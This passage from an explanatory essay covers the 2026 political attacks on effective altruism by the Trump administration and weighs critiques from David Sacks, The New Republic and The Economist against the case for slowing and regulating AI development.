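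Another objection is "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for Amodei's November plan. The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can afford testing requirements that might ruin small ones. It is a reason to design the rules carefully and to let people outside the industry write them, but it has no bearing on whether the models are dangerous.

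People who want to develop AI quickly may care as much about the distant future as those who want to slow it down. Gebru and Torres argue that accelerationists and effective altruists largely share a vision of a vast, technologically advanced future civilization but disagree about how cautiously to approach it.

### Attacks on effective altruism in 2026

The Trump administration attacked effective altruism itself in 2026. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism" and promised that the United States would never be an effective-altruist country. The secretary of war spoke of "defective altruism", and others in the administration called the philosophy dystopian. The government was also in a dispute with Anthropic, which has roots in the movement and had refused to let the military use its models for some purposes. In October, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in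 *AI #189* that opponents of AI safety measures were attacking their supporters to make the issue partisan.

These attacks did not reliably reflect what the government was doing, since an official can despise effective altruism and still want to know whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Shapira collects reports of a White House summit at which leading AI companies promised to police themselves, an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers, and a split over AI policy among the president's senior aides.

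Calling the philosophy un-American also doesn't answer the argument for slowing AI. Plenty of people who accept that argument reject the philosophy, and the Centre for Effective Altruism told New Humanist that effective altruism and longtermism are best viewed as separate. A government that cares only about living Americans has ample reason to act if the risk is anywhere near Hubinger's 10%, but should probably let developers go ahead if it is one in a million.

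Some attacks on the philosophy contradict one another. In October 2026, an essay in The New Republic objected that an effective altruist would take $10,000 from a programme that helps former prisoners find work and spend it on bednets, which could save up to eight lives by the essay's figures. It complained that the movement coldly ranks distant strangers above neighbours. Torres made nearly the opposite complaint in 2021, that longtermists neglect the world's poor. The essay objects to comparing charities by how many lives they save, so its objection would apply even if nobody had ever thought about extinction.

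The Economist tried to separate the philosophy of effective altruism from the policy questions. It called the movement admirable but dangerous, and said the administration's supporters found it easier to insult effective altruists than to answer their arguments about AI. It credited effective altruists with repeatedly predicting how fast AI would advance and agreed that they had a point about the risks, noting that OpenAI had cancelled the release of a model in September because it seemed too dangerous in testing.

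It criticized the arithmetic, mostly by restating the problems of cluelessness and fanaticism. It also held that an argument with an intolerable conclusion must contain a hidden mistake. That is a good reason to doubt the astronomical value thesis, but people who agree still have to find the mistake.

The Economist worried most about power. Effective altruists helped start OpenAI and Anthropic because they thought people who understood AI's dangers should control it, and by creating competing companies they probably sped up AI development. Many of them, according to the article, believe that only they can be trusted with AI. This worry doesn't depend on any view about future generations, and it supports outside testing and government powers over AI companies more than it supports leaving those companies alone.
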